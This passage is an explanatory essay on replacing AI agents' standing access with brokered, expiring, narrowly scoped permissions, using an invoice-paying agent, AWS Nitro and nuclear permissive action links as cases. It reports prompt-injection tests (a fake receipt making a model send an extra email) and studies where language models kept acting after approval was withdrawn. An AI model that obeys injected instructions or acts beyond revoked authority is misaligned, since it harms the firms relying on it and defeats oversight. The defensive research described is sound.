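3. The broker looks up the orders, delivery records and suppliers' account numbers itself and compares them with the request. It also checks that the total is within the firm's weekly limit of $50,000.
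4. The broker issues a token that covers those 30 payments and lasts 20 minutes.
5. Just before each payment leaves, the payment system checks it against the token and checks that nobody has withdrawn the approval.
6. The token stops working after 20 minutes, or sooner if the agent finishes.
7. The log keeps the request, the rule that allowed it and the result of each payment.

### An identity that can't pay anyone

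The agent needs a credential before it can ask the broker for one, a problem that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the bootstrap paradox. Its solution is a starting credential that proves only which program is asking. The agent gets a separate credential, which lets it act, only after a check of the user, the rules and the particular request. This separation means that a thief who steals the starting credential can't send money with it alone.

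CrowdStrike, a security company that sells access controls, makes a similar distinction between being eligible for a right and having that right active. The agent is eligible to pay suppliers all week, but it can pay them only during a 20-minute window. If someone steals its identity on Saturday and asks the broker for access, the broker will refuse unless matched invoices are waiting.

An agent's identity can be permanent. Microsoft recommends keeping it stable and limiting how long the agent's rights last, so that a firm can manage the same agent from introduction to retirement. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) adds that agents shouldn't impersonate their users. According to CyberScoop, the six agencies' guidance also recommends that each agent carry a verified, cryptographically secured identity.

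### What the broker has to check for itself

Few organisations set employees' permissions task by task, because nobody had time to change a person's access every time they started something new. Most gave out roles such as "accounts payable" instead. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle, because an agent's task arrives as text that software can read and use to work out the permissions when someone assigns the work.

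The broker can't rely on the agent's description of the task, though. An agent deceived by a forged invoice will request payment as if the invoice were real. In the experiment in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a human-reviewed file lists the permitted actions and resources for each task, and the model can't write or extend it. The firm's equivalent is the purchase order. The broker issues no token for an invoice without a matching order, even if the agent has accepted the invoice as genuine.

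Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, distinguish information that helps carry out a permission from authority to enlarge it. Suppose a user allows an agent to send a report to a business partner. The agent can get the partner's address from a trusted directory, but an instruction in a retrieved document to copy in somebody else can't add a recipient, even though both texts are relevant to the task. Similarly, the broker can look up which account to pay in the firm's supplier file, but a line in an invoice can't change that account.

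This makes the supplier file and the order system more attractive to a thief. If a dishonest employee can both place a false order and record a false delivery, the broker will approve the invoice and every later check will pass.

### A token for 30 payments

Ordinary permissions are often broader than the task requires. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets one program act on a user's account at another service without the user's password. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of the request "transfer $100 from my account to Bob", which OAuth turns into a much broader permission that also covers transfers the user never asked for. The paper proposes granting only the authority the stated task requires, with none remaining afterwards.

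*RFC 9396*, an extension to OAuth, already allows narrower requests. One of its examples authorises a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A" and names the merchant's account. The firm's token could contain 30 entries like that one. This would work only if the bank or the firm's payment system could read and enforce those details.

Zhou and Zhang give an example of how such details get lost. A user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly. But when it issues the credential, it writes only "may send mail". The mail service then checks the credential, finds it valid and would let the agent send anything to anyone. If P is the set of actions that the user approved and E is the set of actions that the credentials and checks really allow, the system has to satisfy

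$$E \subseteq P$$

so that nothing gets through that the user didn't approve. With a token that says only "may make payments", E would contain every payment the firm's account could make, while P contains 30.

Someone could also steal the token during the 20 minutes it's valid, and anyone who has an ordinary token can use it. The payment system can instead require proof, with each request, that the sender also has a private key that never leaves the agent's machine. In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, a token of this type passed all eight planned tests, including ones that tried to use it without the key and to replay an old proof. It wouldn't stop a thief who had taken over the machine and could use the key there.

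The request needs protection as well as the permission token. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp) describes a system that signed the permission and the request separately. An attacker kept the valid permission and attached a different request to it. The fix was to cover both with a single signature.

### Why access has to expire

Just-in-time access means granting access when a delegate needs it instead of in advance. It is the usual way to reach zero standing privilege, but it works only if the access also ends. CrowdStrike warns that an approval process that grants access indefinitely only postpones the problem, and Microsoft warns that temporary access with no expiry becomes permanent in practice.

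Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to count the excess. At each step t of a task with T steps, let A be the set of permissions the agent could use and P the set that the step requires. The total excess is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |A_t \setminus P_t|$$

which counts one unit for every unneeded permission at every step.

A short version of the invoice job has three steps that each need one permission: reading the mailbox, writing in the ledger and sending money. If the agent has all three permissions throughout, it has two it doesn't need at each step, for a total excess of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If it gets each permission when first needed and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If it has each permission only during the step that needs it, the total is zero.

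Granting access on demand has halved the total, but it has removed only the permissions that the agent held too early. The other three units come from permissions that the agent kept after it had finished with them, and they are the same whether the firm grants everything at the start or one thing at a time. The agent has all three permissions when the job ends under both arrangements, so approving each one separately has still left the firm with the standing power it wanted to avoid.

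Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 simulated jobs of four to seven steps. Granting all of a job's permissions at the start produced an average excess of 26 units, and granting them on demand without expiry produced 13. Leftover permissions accounted for 13 units of both totals. Access that ended with each step left none, but only because the researchers had specified exactly what every step needed. A real broker has to work that out and will sometimes get it wrong.

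They also ran one simulated email job with Qwen2 7B, a small language model. After the model had sent an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt that contained a request to send another to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine runs where the permission to send was still active, and in none of the three where it had expired. Expiry helped here because the model no longer had permission to send, but a test of one job with one small model can't establish how often it helps.

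How short the period should be depends on the job. Ibrahim and Li give "expires in 10 seconds" as an example of a condition on a delegation, which would suit one payment but not a slow run of 30 payments. Bucci and colleagues regard a time limit as a practical way to reduce how long someone could use outdated access, but they say it doesn't replace the underlying rule that access must end when the reason for it does. If the firm cancels the run after five minutes, the remaining 15 minutes of access are no longer justified.

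### A check as each payment leaves

The broker approves the run at 2:00, and the agent may not reach the last invoice until 2:15. In between, a manager could dispute an invoice or a supplier could send a corrected one. A check at 2:00 can't catch either, so the payment system needs to check again just before it sends each payment.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 published and since repaired security faults in three AI agent products. In 12, the agent did something its approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. For example, somebody could rewrite a script after a user had approved running it.

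Even a check made at the right moment can fail if it tests each fact separately. Suppose one manager approves an invoice by its number. The supplier then sends a corrected version for a larger amount, and a second manager approves it but later withdraws her approval. A careless payment system might check only that the invoice number has a live approval, which the first manager gave, and that somebody once approved the current version, as the second manager did. Both checks would pass, even though no approval still in force covers the larger amount. Santos-Grueiro proposes requiring one complete justification, in which the same approval covers the invoice, the version and the payment.

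Telling the agent the rule and relying on it to notice changes is simpler but unreliable. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five language models. When nothing alerted them that an approval was no longer valid, all five usually finished the job without authority, even when they could have looked up the change. Timely notices prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by three of the models, but fewer by the other two.

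A check outside the model worked better. In one set of tests, coding agents repaired software and prepared to publish it while the researcher withdrew approval. A system that checked only whether the software had changed let through all 12 unauthorised releases, while one that also checked the approval let through none. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents published to a test area where they had permission. The checking added less than a thousandth of a second on average, so speed is not a good reason to omit it. However, Santos-Grueiro's guarantees depend on the firm listing every relevant fact and routing every payment through the check.

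Spending limits need a shared count when several agents draw on the same budget. Suppose the agent divides the run between two helpers and gives each a limit of $30,000. Both can stay within their limits and still spend $60,000 together, which is $10,000 over the firm's weekly limit. Zhou and Zhang propose reserving the money before each payment, with the check and the reservation made as one indivisible action. Otherwise both helpers could see the same last $5,000 and spend it.

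Retries can break the limit too. A $2,000 payment may have gone through even if the bank's reply never reaches the agent. A fixed reference number lets the bank recognise and ignore a second attempt if the request is repeated exactly, as ordinary software does. But an agent might instead send two payments of $1,000, which the bank would treat as new requests. Until someone finds out what happened to the original payment, the payment system should count that $2,000 as spent.

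### Stopping a run that has already started

At 2:10 the manager learns that several of the invoices may be fraudulent and cancels the run. Cancelling the token blocks any new request that uses it, but may not stop a payment the agent has already placed in the bank's queue, because the bank may not check the token again.

Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why the obvious signs that an agent has stopped are unreliable. The software may confirm the cancellation, the agent's program may exit and the token may no longer be valid, while a helper on another company's computers is still working through a queue it received earlier. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that the pause, reject and cancel features in six widely used agent frameworks didn't reliably stop actions already under way.

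Zhu and Wang block an action at the system where it would take effect. The firm first ends the run's authority, so that nobody can issue new access under it. Every system that could still act on the old authority, such as the bank connection, must then install its own barrier and account for whatever it accepted before the barrier was in place. In their tests, a delayed action got through when the controller only cancelled the task or only ended the authority centrally. With the barriers in place, the action failed, even after a restart. The tests were small and used their own software, without any outside provider.

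The system also reports "indeterminate" when a provider can't confirm that it has stopped, rather than counting a timeout as success. This is more useful to the manager than a green tick, because she knows to phone the bank.

No design can guarantee that a cancellation takes effect before a payment goes out. If both arrive at the same instant, the system has to process one first, and the firm can't recall money it has already sent. A short delay before large payments would give the manager a better chance of cancelling in time.

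### Passing work to a helper

The agent might have a second agent read the invoices. A firm could forbid this, but Bucci and colleagues warn that a ban tends to backfire. A delegate that can't pass on a small part of its access may share the whole credential instead, just as an office worker who can't give a colleague access to one folder shares a password. Bucci and colleagues would let delegates pass access on as long as each handover can only narrow it.

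Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a rule for the shrinking. A scope consists of permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D and forbidden combinations of actions X. When one agent passes work to another, the system combines the first agent's scope with the limits of the second agent's role:

$$R_{\text{helper}} = R_{\text{agent}} \cap R_{\text{role}}, \qquad X_{\text{helper}} = X_{\text{agent}} \cup X_{\text{role}}$$

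The system gives the helper only the permissions that the main agent and the helper's role share, and applies the prohibitions of both. If the main agent may read invoices and pay suppliers, and the helper's role allows it to read invoices and edit supplier details, the helper may only read invoices. Money the main agent has already spent also counts against the helper's budget. Muruaga proves that the most damage an agent can do never increases from one agent in the chain to the next.

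The forbidden combinations cover permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. An agent that may read confidential files and send email could do either but not both in one session. Muruaga tested this under worst-case assumptions about the model, inserting the attacker's command directly after the agent's first legitimate action. In one well-known set of tests, the rate of data theft fell from 75–100% to zero. A separate rule, which compared each action with the declared task, cut the success rate of attempts to manipulate data or settings from 90.5% to 12.1%.

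The remaining 12.1% arises because the method checks types of action and doesn't examine every detail of a request. It could allow "pay supplier" even if the account number was wrong, so the firm still needs the token that names each account.

Withdrawing access from a chain is harder than granting it. Suppose the purchasing department uses the same helper to read its own contracts. If the firm cancels the invoice run and shuts down everything beneath it, purchasing loses its helper too. If the firm shuts down only the agents it set up itself, it may miss one that a vendor's agent added. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing a single link and keeping any agent that still has a valid permission from another source.

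### Letting a separate system make the payment

The agent doesn't need even a narrow token. It could draft the 30 payments, and a separate program could send them. That program would contain no language model, never read an invoice and accept only a list of payments in a fixed format.

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes an agent service that the company built this way. The agent runs in an isolated container with no access to passwords or tokens, and a separate gateway holds the credentials for the agent's tools. The agent can read a project, but its proposed changes go into a waiting area. After the agent stops, other software filters the changes, removes any secrets from them and enforces limits, such as a maximum of three proposed code changes per run.

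An instruction hidden in an invoice can't make an agent reveal a key it doesn't have. It can still affect what the agent drafts, so the firm depends on the filter between the draft and the bank. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations merge code changes automatically, and whether anyone reviews them first depends on the settings. If the firm's payment program sent whatever it received, the agent would have nearly all the power of the bank key without holding it.

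### Two people or two parts of a key

The firm may want a second party to approve large payments. The simplest way is a rule in the payment software that any payment over $10,000 also needs a manager's approval, but whoever administers the software can switch that rule off.

Splitting the key gives stronger protection. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Any two holders can recover the secret because two points determine a line. One holder alone cannot, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. For example, if the secret is 7 and the line rises by 4 at each step, the holders at positions 1 and 2 get the numbers 11 and 15. Together they can calculate 2 × 11 − 15 = 7. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic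 in which one part reveals nothing about the secret.

The firm could give one part of the key to the payment program, one to the finance manager and one to a director, and require any two parts to be used together. The agent then can't get a large payment through on its own, and the firm can still pay its suppliers when the manager is on holiday. But once two holders combine their parts, the whole key exists on some computer, and someone could copy it. Newer methods avoid this by having each holder's device calculate part of the signature, so the complete key never exists in one place.

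Neither arrangement ensures that the second person reads what they approve.

### The same methods for people and vendors

A human administrator can work much as the agent does. In the model CrowdStrike describes, an administrator who needs to repair a database requests access, and the system checks who is asking, the state of their computer and the organisation's rules. The access ends automatically after the repair. Some systems keep checking during the session and can end it early if, for example, the administrator's laptop shows signs of an intruder. CrowdStrike admits that people often bypass the process when they have to wait too long for access.

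A vendor's engineers sometimes need to see a customer's data to fix a fault. Under customer-approved access, the engineer asks someone at the customer for permission, stating what they need, why and for how long. If that person approves, the vendor's system opens and records a session for the agreed period. This would have suited the government agencies whose records Opexus held, since they couldn't close an engineer's account themselves.

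The customer's approval controls only the access route that the vendor built to require it. The vendor's own administrators may have other ways in, and the customer usually has to take the vendor's or an auditor's word that they don't. And if the customer's systems fail at 3 a.m., the customer will probably approve the request quickly or have arranged in advance for the vendor to go ahead without asking.

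The customer can also keep the encryption key. The vendor then stores only encrypted data, and its software has to call the customer's key system whenever it needs to read the data. If the customer stops answering those calls, the stored data becomes useless to the vendor and to anyone who steals it. If the customer manages the key on the vendor's equipment, the vendor still runs the machine that uses it. Keeping the key on the customer's premises avoids this.

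A customer who keeps the encryption key still can't protect data while the vendor's software is working on it, because the software needs the data in readable form. Some cloud services try to reduce this exposure by preventing their own operators from accessing the machines that process the data. Customers who keep their own key also risk losing the data if they lose the only copy of the key.

### Where the power goes

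These mechanisms reduce what the delegate can do, but somebody still has to be able to pay the suppliers.

| Mechanism | What it removes | Power that remains during the task | Who holds the power now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access that expires | Idle and leftover access | Everything the grant covers, until it ends | The broker |
| Token for named payments | The ability to pay other accounts or amounts | The listed payments | The broker, and whoever maintains orders and supplier details |
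| Check at each payment | Payments on withdrawn or outdated approvals | Payments with a current approval | The payment system, and whoever records approvals |
| Shared spending limit | Overspending by several agents together | Spending up to the limit | Whoever sets the limit |
| Shrinking delegation | A helper with more power than the agent that appointed it | The part of the access that was passed on | The system that calculates each scope |
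| Separate execution | The agent's custody of keys | Influence over what the agent drafts | The payment program and those who configure its filter |
| Two-person or split-key approval | One party's ability to act alone | Joint action by enough of the holders | The holders, together |
| Customer-approved vendor access | An engineer's freedom to enter at will | What the engineer can see and change in the session | The customer, and the vendor that runs the approval system |
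| Keys the customer keeps | The vendor's ability to read stored data alone | Data in readable form while the vendor processes it | Whoever runs the customer's key system |

The broker appears in only some of these rows, but in the invoice run it holds nearly all the power, because it can issue a token for any payment at any hour. The people who write its rules are now the firm's most powerful insiders. They have as much standing power as the broker, since one of them could raise the weekly limit from $50,000 to $5 million or add an account to the supplier list.

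The proofs behind these designs rely on assumptions that are reasonable for a proof, but a firm has to make sure they hold. Muruaga assumes that an attacker can't compromise the parts that decide on requests, enforce the decisions and manage the keys. Santos-Grueiro assumes that the services that issue approvals are honest.

The broker can reach the whole account, just as the agent could have with standing access, so it reduces the firm's expected loss only if it is less likely to fail. There is good reason to expect that, because the broker applies fixed rules, doesn't treat text in invoices as instructions and is small enough for someone to inspect. But a mistake in its rules affects every agent, contractor and vendor that depends on it.

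Organisations usually protect the rules through separation of duties. One person proposes a change, another approves it, and neither can edit the log, which goes to a system that the broker's administrators don't control. This fails if the two conspire, and a firm with one IT employee can't do it. The log helps identify who changed a limit, but usually only after the money has been lost.

The firm can also keep the bank key in a hardware security module, a device that signs payments without releasing the key, so a thief can't copy it. But the device signs whatever the broker sends it, so a thief who controls the broker can make payments without the key. A daily limit at the bank is better protection against this, if the broker and its administrators can't change it. The firm must set that limit high enough for its busiest day, so a thief could still take a good deal on other days.

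Bucci and colleagues recommend separating the system that decides on requests from the one that enforces the decisions. If the payment system keeps its own record, an auditor can compare what the broker allowed with what the firm paid and easily spot a payment that appears in only one record. The comparison won't reveal a bad rule that both systems followed correctly.

The broker's administrators could use time-limited access as well, but some system has to grant it, and that system needs administrators too. The broker will also break down at some point, possibly when invoices are due, so most firms keep an emergency account that works without it. This account is a permanent login with the power to pay anyone, though firms can lock its password in a safe, split the password between two directors and set off an alarm whenever anyone uses the account.

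A small firm is likely to buy its broker as a service. The vendor would then be able to issue access for all its customers, much as Salesloft held the tokens of every company that used Drift. An intruder would gain more from breaking into that vendor than from stealing any one customer's bank login. The firm can limit the damage by keeping control of the bank key and the daily limit, but it then has to run part of the system itself.

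## Would removing standing power let organisations automate more?

An access broker costs money to buy and run, and it gives a great deal of power to the people who write its rules. A firm that accepts both will want something in return, ideally the ability to hand over work that is now too risky to delegate.

The argument that it would get this has four premises:

1. The organisation holds back the work because it fears a loss, and not because the delegate would do the work badly.
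2. The delegate can do the work with borrowed access.
3. Lending access costs less than it saves.
4. The organisation still judges what it approves.

All four have to be true of the same task. If the invoice agent can manage with narrow, temporary access and people think before they approve its requests, the argument depends on what the controls cost and on whether fear of loss is what keeps organisations from automating more.

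### What the controls are worth

The invoice agent would save the firm $200,000 a year, but its 5% yearly chance of losing $5 million made it too risky to use. Suppose half of that 5% comes from failures while the agent is idle, such as a thief using its login on a Sunday, and half from failures during the Friday payment run. A broker and the other new controls cost $40,000 a year.

If the agent's access ends after each run, only the Friday half of the risk remains. The expected loss falls from $250,000 to 2.5% of $5 million, which is $125,000, and the firm's yearly gain is

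$$200{,}000 - 40{,}000 - 125{,}000 = 35{,}000$$

The firm should now accept, though the margin is small. But the equal split is a guess. If less than 36% of the risk fell in idle time, the remaining expected loss would exceed the $160,000 left after paying for the controls, and the firm should still refuse.

A firm with $2 million in reserve should refuse anyway, because the agent can still lose $5 million on a Friday. A 2.5% chance of that each year amounts to about a 40% chance over 20 years.

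Suppose the broker also limits each run to $50,000. The worst loss in a run is then $50,000 instead of $5 million, so the expected loss falls to $1,250 and the gain rises to $158,750.

| Arrangement | New controls per year | Yearly chance of serious failure | Reach | Expected loss | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing access | None | 5% | $5 million | $250,000 | −$50,000 |
| Access ends after each run | $40,000 | 2.5% | $5 million | $125,000 | $35,000 |
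| The same, with a $50,000 cap on each run | $40,000 | 2.5% | $50,000 | $1,250 | $158,750 |
| The same, with staff checking every invoice | $180,000 | 2.5% | $50,000 | $1,250 | $18,750 |

The cap reduces the expected loss far more than the time limit does. If the firm capped the runs but left the login on all week, the expected loss would be $2,500, only $1,250 more than with both controls. This comparison holds only if nobody can start extra runs. A thief with a permanent login could start 20 runs on a Sunday and take $1 million, $50,000 at a time. The firm can prevent this by switching off access between runs or by setting a weekly limit at the bank.

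The $1,250 is also right only if somebody notices a failure before the next run. A forger who got the whole $50,000 every Friday for ten weeks would take $500,000, which would raise the expected loss to $12,500. The firm could bear that loss, because the thefts would have to continue for 128 weeks before the expected loss used up the $160,000.

Leaving out the broker is a more serious omission, because it can reach the whole account. If the broker had a 1% yearly chance of a failure that cost the firm $5 million, the expected loss would grow by $50,000 and the gain would shrink to $108,750. If the chance were about 3.2%, the gain would disappear, unless the bank's own limit reduced the loss.

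Requiring approval can also use up the benefit. If staff have to check every invoice, the controls might cost $180,000 a year and the gain would fall to $18,750. The extra $140,000 would achieve very little, because the cap leaves only $1,250 of expected loss for the checks to prevent. Even without the cap, perfect checking would save at most $125,000, which is less than the extra cost. On these figures, the firm should cap the run and have people check only unusual invoices.

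Organisations find such controls expensive in practice. *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* (2026), by the research firm Forrester, uses the term "trust tax" for the cost of logging every action an agent takes and being able to defend it to an auditor. Forrester considers that cost too high at present, and reports that even Bank of New York, which it places among the most advanced regulated companies, hasn't yet had the full benefit of agents. Borrowed access might reduce the cost a little, since a broker records each grant as it makes it, but someone still has to explain the records to the auditor.

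A large company can spread the cost of one broker across 50 jobs, but a small firm that would save $30,000 a year by automating its invoices can't justify $40,000 of controls, however well they work. The premise that lending access costs less than it saves is therefore more likely to hold for large organisations, and for controls that run without people.

### A cloud that its own staff can't enter

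Amazon Web Services (AWS) has removed a large amount of standing power from its own employees. Its customers rent computers in Amazon's data centres, and several may share one machine. A program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. Administrators of an ordinary hypervisor have full access to the machine, so customers have to trust the provider's staff.

AWS says that nobody can log in to machines that use Nitro, a design it launched in 2017, or read what customers are running on them. Staff can do maintenance only through a fixed set of commands. The system checks and records each command, and none gives access to customers' data.

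Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of a review by the security company NCC Group, describe how the commands work. An administrator gets a token that soon expires and covers only certain machines. Quotas also limit how many machines one person can affect by misusing a token. The design has no emergency procedure for bypassing these protections, whereas most firms keep an emergency account for their broker. According to the review, AWS chose a design in which a malicious insider could do about as much harm as a minor hardware fault.

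The review found no gaps in the design and concluded that the design fully supports all seven of AWS's security claims. But AWS commissioned the review, and Redford and Kuan relied on interviews with its engineers and documents it supplied. They ran no practical tests and did not examine the hypervisor itself, the low-level software on Nitro's special hardware or the physical security of the data centres. Liguori, a vice-president at AWS, writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the reviewers "affirmed our claims". That is generous to AWS, because Redford and Kuan say explicitly that they can't vouch for whether the machines match the design.

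AWS has since given customers other reasons to believe it. The company has added the restrictions on staff to its service terms, so customers can hold it to them. AWS also plans to let outsiders inspect one newer component's source code and the mathematical proofs that the component works as intended.

Locking out Amazon's staff doesn't protect a customer from every attacker. In *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits examines a related product, a sealed compartment inside the machine that a customer rents. The company warns that an attacker can target the compartment from that machine, which is the only thing with direct access to it. The customer's own engineers may therefore be a greater risk than Amazon's.

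It is much harder to tell whether the design led regulated customers to hand over more work. There seem to be no public figures, and a bank that moved its records to AWS may have done so for the price. On 15 January 2026 AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud, which also runs on Nitro. The launch suggests that some customers wanted more than Nitro alone gave them. Amazon's *AWS Launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and Announces Expansion Across Europe* promises that customers can keep even records such as user roles and permissions entirely within the EU. CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* interprets the product as a response to European policy and to questions that increasingly come up in tenders for regulated and public-sector work.

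Futurum Group's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure* lists ITZBund, which provides computing for the German federal government, and the insurer Swiss Life Germany among the customers who supported the launch. Regulated organisations were evidently interested, but they were getting European staff and storage along with the locked machines, so their interest doesn't show what the locks achieved by themselves.

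Some of the remaining worries are about power that Nitro never removed. InfoQ (2026) reports that one commenter asked what would prevent a "remote kill switch" if Amazon's headquarters or the US government ordered the service shut down. Others asked whether code written in the United States could contain a backdoor. Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* (2026) notes that Amazon in the United States still has overall control, though with safeguards. Nitro restrains individual employees, but it can't restrain the company that writes and signs the software in the same way. That company could do a customer great harm by turning the machines off, even if it never read any of the customer's data.

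AWS abolished its engineers' power to read customers' data, rather than letting them borrow it when needed. It could do this because maintaining a computer doesn't require reading what is on it. The invoice agent, by contrast, has to read invoices and be able to send money. Nitro is good evidence that an organisation can find powers a job never needed and remove them permanently, but it is much weaker evidence about jobs that need dangerous powers for 20 minutes a week.

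### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

In 1961, worry about custody stopped the US government from delegating. It had sent about 500 nuclear warheads to Europe for its NATO allies' forces. Americans formally kept custody, but some of the bombs were on allied aircraft that stood ready to take off. Members of the congressional committee on atomic energy asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of them, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, a National Security Archive briefing reprinted by OpEdNews. President Kennedy also doubted the legality, the Archive reports.

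From January 1961 the Kennedy administration sent the allies almost no more nuclear warheads while it studied the problem. Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a disturbed individual might fire one. Neither fear had much to do with how well allied crews could fly, so this is a clear case of the risk of misuse blocking delegation to competent people.

The proposed answer was a permissive action link, a lock inside the weapon that would keep it from working until someone entered a code. An ally could then have the bomb on its own aircraft while the Americans kept the code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered such devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those assigned to American forces. The order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (The White House, 1962), has a memo attached from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

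Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty. It could stop a single disturbed person, satisfy the legal and political requirements for American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, or make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it. He thought the available locks would probably stop a disturbed individual and would deter troops. But a thief would have time to get round the lock, so it couldn't fully protect a stolen weapon unless the weapon destroyed itself when someone tried.

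The lock's effect also depended on who had the code. Wiesner pointed out that commanders could keep the code at any level, and could even give it to the American officer guarding the weapon. That officer could then make the weapon ready as quickly as before, so the lock would do little to restrain him. A firm has the same problem if it installs a broker but lets the person who requests access also approve it.

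So far, the locks fit the argument for removing standing power quite well, but it is less clear that they were what allowed the Americans to delegate more. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) records how officials explained the decision to resume sending warheads on 1 May. They planned to send about 1,000 more, bringing the total to roughly 1,580 by July. Kennedy had directed that the locks get top priority, but Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told the committee that the warheads would go before the locks.

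So the Americans resumed, relying on a control that they planned to install. Gilpatric also gave reasons unrelated to locks. The United States had sold its allies missiles and aircraft designed for nuclear warheads and felt obliged to supply the warheads, and its military commander in Europe wanted allied forces to have them. Gilpatric conceded that making the sales first was "putting the cart before the horse". Senator Henry Jackson objected that the plan amounted to proliferation.

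Kennedy also limited which nuclear weapons aircraft could carry. For the time being, Turkish strike aircraft would get none, and no aircraft on alert would carry two-stage weapons, a more powerful type. The locks couldn't be used on every weapon that needed them, because they turned out to be too heavy for the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear weapon that infantry fired from a recoilless gun.

In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) raised the programme's status further. According to a newspaper headline reproduced by the National Security Archive (2015), the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that the number of warheads in NATO's forces had doubled in five years, to about 7,000. This doesn't show that the locks caused the increase, because the growth began before anyone installed them, the alliance had its own reasons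 for wanting more weapons, and a total for all NATO forces doesn't show how many the allies got.

The episode shows that worry about custody can hold back delegation, and that a credible plan to separate possession from use can help a government resume it. It isn't much of a guide to routine work, though. The lock added almost no delay or expense in daily use because everyone hoped the code would never be entered, whereas the invoice agent needs its access every Friday, so any delay or expense recurs. A firm can also limit the damage from misuse by capping a payment run at $50,000, but a lock can't reduce the damage a nuclear weapon does once someone has the code.

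### When fear of loss isn't the obstacle

Removing standing power reduces the expected loss and adds to the cost of controls, but it doesn't make the work more valuable. Suppose the invoice agent misreads so many invoices that employees spend most of their time correcting it, and it saves the firm only $30,000 a year. If controls cost $40,000 a year, the firm would lose $10,000 a year even with no chance of a serious failure.

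Unreliable agents may limit automation in many organisations more than standing power does. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) describes *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study led by Melissa Pan that surveyed more than 300 teams with agents in use. Reliability was their main difficulty in development. Replacing an agent's standing access with a token that expires wouldn't make it more reliable at tasks such as matching invoices with orders.

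Many organisations also struggled to identify uses for agents that would bring benefits soon, according to a survey The Information ran of its readers for a sponsored article. Technical, security and organisational problems held them back too, while resistance from employees ranked last. The research firm Gartner expects that companies could cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and inadequate risk controls, according to the news site Forkast. Better control of access would directly address only the inadequate risk controls, and might raise costs.

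Security ranks first in other surveys. DataRobot (2026), which sells software for building agents, asked about barriers to using agents for mission-critical work, where there is almost no tolerance for failure. The most common answer was security risks (73%), followed by the difficulty of connecting agents to older systems (56%) and high costs (43%), while 38% said that people in the organisation didn't trust agents. Forrester goes further and calls risk management "the real constraint". Its supporting figure is that 49% of security decision-makers name agents as a concern, but looking for risks is part of their job.

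These findings conflict less than they seem to. The teams in Pan's survey were already using agents, so the survey would have missed any team that security worries had stopped. DataRobot's *The Unmet AI Needs Survey 2026* (2026) covered 413 practitioners and leaders in highly regulated industries, who have more to lose and more regulators to satisfy than most. Exposure could easily be the main obstacle for a bank's payment system but a minor one for a retailer that wants help with product descriptions.

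Even DataRobot's 73% figure for "security risks" doesn't measure how much more work organisations would automate if they ended standing power. Respondents could choose several barriers, and removing one may leave a project blocked by another. "Security risks" also covers dangers, such as forged invoices, that would remain if access ended between tasks. About a third of respondents expected to have mission-critical agents by the end of 2026 anyway.

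Surveys of adoption don't settle the matter either. Forkast reports a Cisco survey of large customers in which 85% were experimenting with agents and only 5% had them in production. Another Forkast article cites Gartner's 2026 survey of chief information officers, in which 17% of organisations had deployed agents and over 60% planned to within two years. Cisco and Gartner surveyed different groups and probably defined deployment differently. Security concerns could explain the gap between trying agents and using them, but so could agents being unreliable or not worth the money.

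A firm can run a trial, rather than rely on surveys, to find out whether reliability or exposure is holding it back. For a few months, the agent matches invoices and drafts payments but has no power to send money, while staff pay the invoices as usual. If the drafts are poor, the firm has a reliability problem and should leave the access broker for later. If the drafts are good and the manager still won't let the agent pay anyone, exposure is the likely reason, and narrow, temporary access might change the manager's mind.

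How reliable an agent needs to be depends partly on the exposure. One bad mistake in 10,000 invoices is unacceptable if it could cost $5 million, but acceptable if it could cost $50,000. A cap can therefore make an imperfect agent good enough for the job. It can't do that for an agent that gets one invoice in ten wrong, because people would still spend too much time correcting its mistakes.

### Standing access for low-stakes work

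An organisation can grant standing power for some work and withhold it for the rest. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev et al., February 2026) proposes that agents keep standing permissions for routine work if the stakes are low and the effects are easy to reverse. An agent could qualify by belonging to the organisation, having a current safety certificate or having a good enough reputation. For high-stakes work, such as in healthcare or critical infrastructure, agents would get only task-bound access, which a person or another outside party would approve where appropriate.

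Their reason for the easier terms is that negotiating a delegation, writing down its conditions and verifying the result can take more effort than a short, simple task is worth. They suggest that below some level of complexity, an organisation should skip the procedure and just have the work done.

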